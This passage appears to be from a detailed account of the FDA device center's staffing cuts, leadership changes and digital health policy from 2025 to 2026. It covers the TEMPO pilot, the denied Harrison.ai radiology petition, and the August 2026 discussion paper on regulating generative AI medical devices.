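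AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, objected. Its chief executive, Scott Whitaker, argued that without the new AI experts, reviews would go to people who did not know the field and would decide more slowly and perhaps too cautiously.

A week later the FDA began to call people back. *FDA rehires some laid-off staff, though some fear lasting damage to trust* (Al-Faruque, 2025) quotes a device reviewer who said "many or most" of the center's reviewers had heard from the agency. The FDA did not release a number. The reviewer suspected that industry pressure was the reason, especially over staff whose salaries came from companies' review fees. Steven Grossman, a consultant on FDA policy, pointed out that this funding gave nobody legal protection, because the fees pay for positions, not particular people.

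The second round was a formal reduction in force. The health department announced in late March that it would shrink from 82,000 to 62,000 employees. About half of the cuts would be layoffs, including 3,500 at the FDA. The department promised to spare device reviewers and inspectors.

The notices went out on April 1. MedTech Dive reported that some device center employees found out when their badges no longer opened the doors. The cuts fell mainly on the management and communications offices but also removed leaders from the office that runs the programs for reviews, recalls and injury reports. Citeline's *CDRH Staff Cuts Focus On Administrative Workers, Spare Reviewers* also reports that reviewers kept their jobs.

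Even so, the April layoffs weakened oversight of devices already on the market. They affected the communications office, which had developed the center's safety alerts. The FDA also fired staff who handled public records requests, and Madris Kinard, a former FDA analyst, warned that without them the agency could not release its monthly data on device injuries and malfunctions. At the start of May, the agency brought back some of the people who processed device records, according to *FDA rehires more staff* in Becker's Hospital Review.

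### Resignations and a shrinking staff

Many others left voluntarily, although the firings probably influenced some of them. Sean Boyd, who ran the device center's regulatory programs, had planned to retire from the uniformed public health service and return to the same job as a civilian. The FDA withdrew the job offer during a hiring freeze in February. Kelly left in March.

MedTech Dive found in federal personnel data that the FDA lost more than 4,400 people, about 21 percent of its workforce, between September 2024 and January 2026. The figure combines layoffs, resignations and retirements, and the health department would not provide a separate figure for the device center.

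The effect on reviews was mixed. The device center authorized 124 new devices in 2025, about as many as the year before, and said it was on course to meet its review deadlines. Lawyers for device companies complained of thinner and less consistent feedback. One said that a client had discussed its analysis of an AI product's performance with the FDA, and that the agency changed its expectations a year later. Change control plans are vulnerable to such reversals because a company has to agree on its performance targets with the FDA in advance.

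### Sonja Fulmer and Jessica Paulsen

Sonja Fulmer, Tazbaz's deputy, led the center through both rounds of cuts. She had been at the FDA for 11 years and had earlier been assistant director for digital health policy. She left in August 2025 to become senior director of health policy at the Mayo Clinic, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *2nd former HHS leader joins Mayo Clinic*.

Jessica Paulsen, who had worked at the FDA for about 15 years, took over. She knew the change control policy well. She was due to brief the advisory committee on managing changes to AI devices at its first meeting, and she helped present the final guidance to companies in January 2025.

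Under Paulsen, the committee met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, a much narrower subject than the previous year's and one near the limit of the FDA's authority. A chatbot offered to treat depression is a device, but one offered only for everyday stress may not be, even if the conversations are similar.

Aguilar reported in December that Paulsen was leaving, but did not say why or where she was going. David McMullen, who had taken part in the November meeting with her, left for Neuralink, a company his office regulated.

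The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) the same month. FDA officials told the auditors that they often had too few staff to check whether companies were carrying out recalls properly. The report covers recalls that began between October 2019 and September 2024, so the shortage was older than the firings. But the 2025 hiring freeze stopped the FDA from filling three recall jobs. The agency also considered its workforce plans obsolete and had not reassessed its staffing needs.

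The GAO's findings are relevant to Tazbaz's approach because letting companies change their products without a new review is safer when the FDA has staff to follow up on problems. The GAO did not, however, examine AI reviews or the Digital Health Center of Excellence.

Congress had meanwhile asked the FDA to report within 90 days on its powers over AI devices, which made the report due in February 2026.

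## Rick Abramson and generative AI devices, 2026

Rick Abramson is the first physician to hold the title of director. He is a Harvard-trained radiologist who ran the radiology service line at HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital system in the United States, and led radiology and AI strategy across its nearly 200 hospitals. In 2022 he became chief medical officer of Annalise.ai, now Harrison.ai, which sells AI that reads chest X-rays and brain scans. He joined the FDA commissioner's office as a senior consultant in June 2025, Radiology Business reported, and took over the center in February 2026.

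Abramson wrote on LinkedIn that the center favored "risk-proportionate" regulation and that he had helped doctors, engineers and policymakers agree on "clear standards of evidence, performance and accountability". Most regulators would support these aims, so the center's August 2026 paper on generative AI gives a better idea of its direction under him. But the FDA had made several large changes to digital health policy before he became director.

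### Policies that predate him

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on clinical decision support. It also let more digital tools count as wellness products, which do not need its review.

The FDA now chooses not to regulate some decision support software that it still considers a medical device. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, therefore oversimplified when she told MedTech Dive that the agency had not changed how it regulates software that counts as a device.

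Abramson was a consultant to the commissioner's office at the time, so he could have contributed to the updates. Radiology Business does not report what he worked on there, and Gonzalez and Newberger attributed the updates to Commissioner Marty Makary.

The TEMPO pilot also predates Abramson's appointment. The FDA published its notice on December 8, 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA's TEMPO Pilot Speeds Up Safe Digital Health Device Access* (2025), and McDermott's *TEMPO pilot enrollment begins* dates the first applications to January 2, 2026. Radiology Business put the launch in February, which makes the pilot look like one of his first acts. The FDA did choose all the participants after he became director.

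### How TEMPO works

The TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) pilot works alongside ACCESS, a Medicare program for chronic conditions that links payments to improvements in patients' health. A manufacturer whose device ACCESS providers use can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements. When it launched the pilot, the FDA said these include premarket authorization and the rules for investigational devices. In return, the manufacturer collects data on how the device performs in ordinary care and shares it with the FDA.

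The law firm summary Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* lists the limits. The FDA plans to admit up to ten US manufacturers in each of four areas:

- early heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, such as high blood pressure
- established conditions of the same kind, such as diabetes
- chronic musculoskeletal pain
- behavioral health, including depression and anxiety

The devices must pose no serious risk and must be for outpatient treatment under a clinician's supervision. ACCESS providers also have to tell patients about the pilot and get their consent.

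Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, became the pilot's first participant in late July 2026. Three more companies had joined by August 21, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. One of them, SonderMind, is creating a smartphone app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety to use alongside therapy or medication. Another, Limbic, has an AI voice agent that provides cognitive behavioral therapy over the phone.

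Limbic's product uses generative AI. The health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI. Patients may therefore get treatment through TEMPO from a kind of device that the agency has never authorized.

The main argument for the pilot is that it gives patients access to low-risk devices while the FDA gathers evidence from real use, which a study before sale may not provide. Companies can also improve their software as they learn.

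The main argument against the pilot is that nobody has shown the FDA that the devices work. The agency acknowledges on its participant page that it has not evaluated their effectiveness for the uses in the pilot. An app that causes no direct harm can still delay better treatment, although supervision by a clinician reduces that risk. The manufacturers collect and report the data themselves, and some may also be ACCESS providers with a financial interest in the results. Many people with depression or back pain improve anyway, so without a comparison group it may be hard to tell whether a device helped.

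### The Harrison.ai petition

In October 2025, while Abramson was a consultant at the FDA, his former company petitioned the agency to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review. The petition covered software that analyzes medical images, moves urgent scans up the queue, helps diagnose lesions that may be cancer, or both detects and diagnoses disease.

A company with clearance for software that finds one lung condition on X-rays would normally need another 510(k) to add a second. Under the petition, a company with an existing clearance could have skipped that step if it monitored the product after sale, trained users and met transparency requirements. The company would have assessed the risk and decided how much monitoring was enough. The FDA objected that it would have no way to evaluate these plans, Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

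The petition drew 48 public comments, most of which opposed it. Harrison.ai's own account, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, emphasizes the broad agreement it found that American patients lack AI tools routine in other countries.

The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026. Its main reason was that a clearance shows only that one device met the standard, and the company may test its next device less well. The agency had looked at several years of cleared submissions for one type of radiology software and found that it had put every one on hold before clearing it, partly because of problems with performance testing or results. Many came from companies that already had an authorization for similar software.

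The FDA also rejected the argument that radiologists would easily notice the software's mistakes. When a program marks a suspicious spot on a screening mammogram, a doctor often can't tell whether the program is right without a biopsy. The agency considered detection and diagnosis different tasks that need different tests, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

Harrison.ai took the holds as a sign that the FDA should reconsider its evidence requirements. The holds alone cannot show whether it should, because reviewers would stop a submission either for a real flaw or for failing to meet an excessive requirement. But they weaken the petition's argument that past clearance shows a company can be trusted with less review. The FDA had reached a similar conclusion about Pre-Cert in 2022.

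The agency suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans instead. Harrison.ai replied that these plans leave the evidence requirements in place. It wants the FDA to rely more on tests of the software alone and less on studies in which several radiologists read the same cases. It also wants the agency to accept more foreign data and to count time saved by radiologists as a clinical benefit.

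Abramson had been director for about six weeks when the FDA turned down his former employer. Neither Carey nor Harrison.ai's statement identifies who made the decision or says whether Abramson recused himself, so the denial doesn't show that he opposed the company or took any part in the decision. He still has a potential conflict of interest, because the FDA could make some of the changes Harrison.ai still wants through guidance, which the center helps write.

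### A discussion paper on generative AI

The center's largest project under Abramson so far is a discussion paper on generative AI devices, published on August 18, 2026. In an FDA press release (2026), Abramson said the paper would start a "critical conversation" about how to allow useful innovation, protect public health and preserve trust.

The FDA stresses on its summary page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is neither guidance nor a policy proposal. The agency also left open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes, an important omission given the legal problems with Pre-Cert.

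Generative AI is hard to test because users can type or say almost anything and the software may answer differently each time. One product may also perform many tasks, which blurs the limits of its intended use.

### Grading risk by independence and harm

The FDA suggests grading each function of a device by how independently it acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The least independent functions only give information, such as a patient's risk of a future heart attack. Functions at the next level direct someone to take an action, those at the third level act under a professional's supervision, and those at the highest level act alone.

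The two measures can give conflicting results. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes several of the agency's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy carries little risk, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care carries a lot. Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without supervision is less risky than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

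The approach resembles the international grid that Patel's working group produced in 2014, but it also covers software that provides care itself.

Several details would make it harder for companies to argue for a lower category. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive. The FDA would consider how a whole conversation might go, since a chat that begins with general facts can end in a recommendation. A function might also carry more risk when its user is a patient, who may be unable to check the answer. The FDA would count sending too many people to the emergency room as a harm, as well as sending too few.

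The law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), points out that the FDA did not explain how the grid relates to device classes I, II and III, or how much evidence each part of the grid would require. The agency also did not clarify which generative AI products are devices, which is the most important question for many developers.

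### Testing a device's competency

The paper's central idea is to assess a generative AI device somewhat as medicine assesses doctors. Doctors take exams, practice under supervision and face further checks during their careers, but nobody tests them on every case they might see. The FDA would similarly combine standard tests, some evaluation in clinical conditions and monitoring after sale.

It would test the finished product, including its instructions, safeguards and user interface. Good scores for the foundation model would probably not be enough, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

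The standard benchmarks would cover safety, clinical proficiency and whether the device performs well across different users and conditions. AI agents that plan and carry out several steps would face extra tests, such as whether they stop for human approval before doing something irreversible.

For a hypothetical chatbot that tells people with diabetes how to adjust their insulin, safety tests would check whether it recognizes an emergency, admits uncertainty and sticks to its task when users try to manipulate it. Proficiency tests would check its dose calculations and whether it asks the right follow-up questions. To test generalizability, testers would rephrase the questions, hold longer conversations and compare results across dialects and patient groups. If the chatbot caught 98 of 100 emergencies that users described at once but only 80 of 100 that emerged late in a conversation, reporting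 only the 89 percent average would obscure a serious weakness.

Public benchmarks have known problems. The questions may have been in a model's training data, the test may have become too easy to separate good models from better ones, or the cases may not represent real patients. The FDA therefore asks whether outside organizations could keep secret test sets and run some of the assessments.

It also calls for the experts who grade the answers to be independent of the device's maker and the model's developer, even when the "expert" is another AI model. That kind of independence would not remove the risk of shared blind spots that Aldo Badano raised in 2024.

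Since benchmarks cannot show how a device will work with real users, the FDA describes five ways to confirm the results:

- running the device on data from past patients
- running it in a clinic while hiding its output from the people giving care
- having trained actors play patients
- asking clinicians to judge its output on real cases
- conducting a prospective study, which could be a randomized trial

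The agency would not necessarily require the last of these. The choice would depend on the device's risk and intended use.

The FDA has not settled what the device should be compared with. For questions without a single right answer, it suggests the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a typical clinician. It also asks whether devices should sometimes be compared with the care patients would otherwise get, including delayed care or none. This choice could decide whether a product passes, because the insulin chatbot might give worse advice than a diabetes specialist but still be better than waiting three months to see one.

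Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for the verification and validation that device makers already do. She thinks a more basic gap is that the FDA does not discuss how a company should set requirements for a product whose outputs vary, although the pass marks depend on those requirements.

### More uncertainty in exchange for monitoring

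The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the company monitors it more closely after sale. The agency describes three ways a company could do this: repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after major changes, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, or watch for signs that performance is declining. It also asks whether AI could do some of the supervising, and who would evaluate that AI.

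Innolitics, which prepares FDA submissions for device companies, considers this the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a product on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. It also expects the change to save companies money. The argument for monitoring is strong, but it does not justify replacing testing before sale, because monitoring finds a dangerous failure only after patients have encountered it.

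Lenz thinks the FDA may need new legal powers to carry out its ideas on monitoring. Under current quality rules, a company must retest a released product when it changes the design, but a generative model's performance can drift without a distinct design change. She also says the device center has offered a similar trade before, in its guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but in her experience has been reluctant to make it.

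The FDA assigns responsibility for monitoring to manufacturers, with possible roles for hospitals, insurers and others. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but "that's not always happening." The FDA would have to check the results with fewer staff than it had in 2024.

### Foundation models from other companies

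Device makers that build on another company's foundation model may know little about how it works. The FDA proposes that model developers voluntarily give the agency confidential information in a "master file", which device makers could cite in their applications. The file could describe the model's training data, its known failures in health care and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to an existing arrangement for drugs, in which the maker of a gel capsule can show the FDA the capsule's ingredients without revealing them to the drug company.

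A master file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective. The FDA concedes that model developers have limited incentive to disclose this information. A file also would not prevent the model from changing, so a device maker would still need a contract or technical controls to handle unexpected updates. The agency asks for advice on both problems.

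Sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorized any generative AI devices. Innolitics says the agency cleared one in December 2025 from UpDoc, a company that follows up with patients between visits. The health department says the FDA has authorized none. They may be using different definitions, because Innolitics describes the product as a conversational AI around a fixed medical protocol.

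### What the comments asked for

The FDA took comments until October 19 and received more than 500, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported grading risk by independence and consequences. It asked for objective criteria and worked examples because two companies might otherwise grade similar devices differently. It also warned that sharp boundaries between categories would encourage companies to design products around them. The Chamber opposed treating software as riskier simply because patients use it. It considered software that prepares a patient for a future appointment much safer than software that recommends an immediate change of medication.

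The Chamber disliked the term "competency" because it thought the word could imply that a device has general, human-like ability. It preferred tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. The two approaches may differ little, because the FDA's proposed benchmarks include many of the same tasks. The wording has more effect on what buyers and patients conclude from a passing score.

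Some lawyers had a related concern about the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. US states license doctors and the FDA regulates products, so an AI that diagnoses patients and prescribes treatment does not fit neatly under either.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals wanted technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The FDA also held that manufacturers should do the monitoring. But a manufacturer can't see everything that happens in a hospital, so it would still depend on doctors to report problems and share data.

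The paper's proposed tests would not cover chatbots sold only for general conversation. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots and AI companions even if their makers do not market them for health. Experts at the advisory committee's November 2025 meeting had warned that people were turning to such products for mental health support and that some chatbots falsely claimed to be therapists.

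Many companies are avoiding regulated uses for now. Levy Friedman said they were focusing on administrative tools until the FDA explained its requirements, because "No one really wants to be the guinea pig." Elad Walach, chief executive of the radiology AI company Aidoc, thought specific guidance would be helpful but not critical.

### New officials above the center

The health department says the comments will inform future guidance, but Covington warned that formal policy could be months or years away. Change control plans took more than five years to get from a discussion paper to final guidance.

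Two officials who could influence that policy, Deputy Commissioner Jared Seehafer and Acting Commissioner Sara Brenner, were not yet in those posts when the center published the paper on August 18. Abramson was still director at the time.
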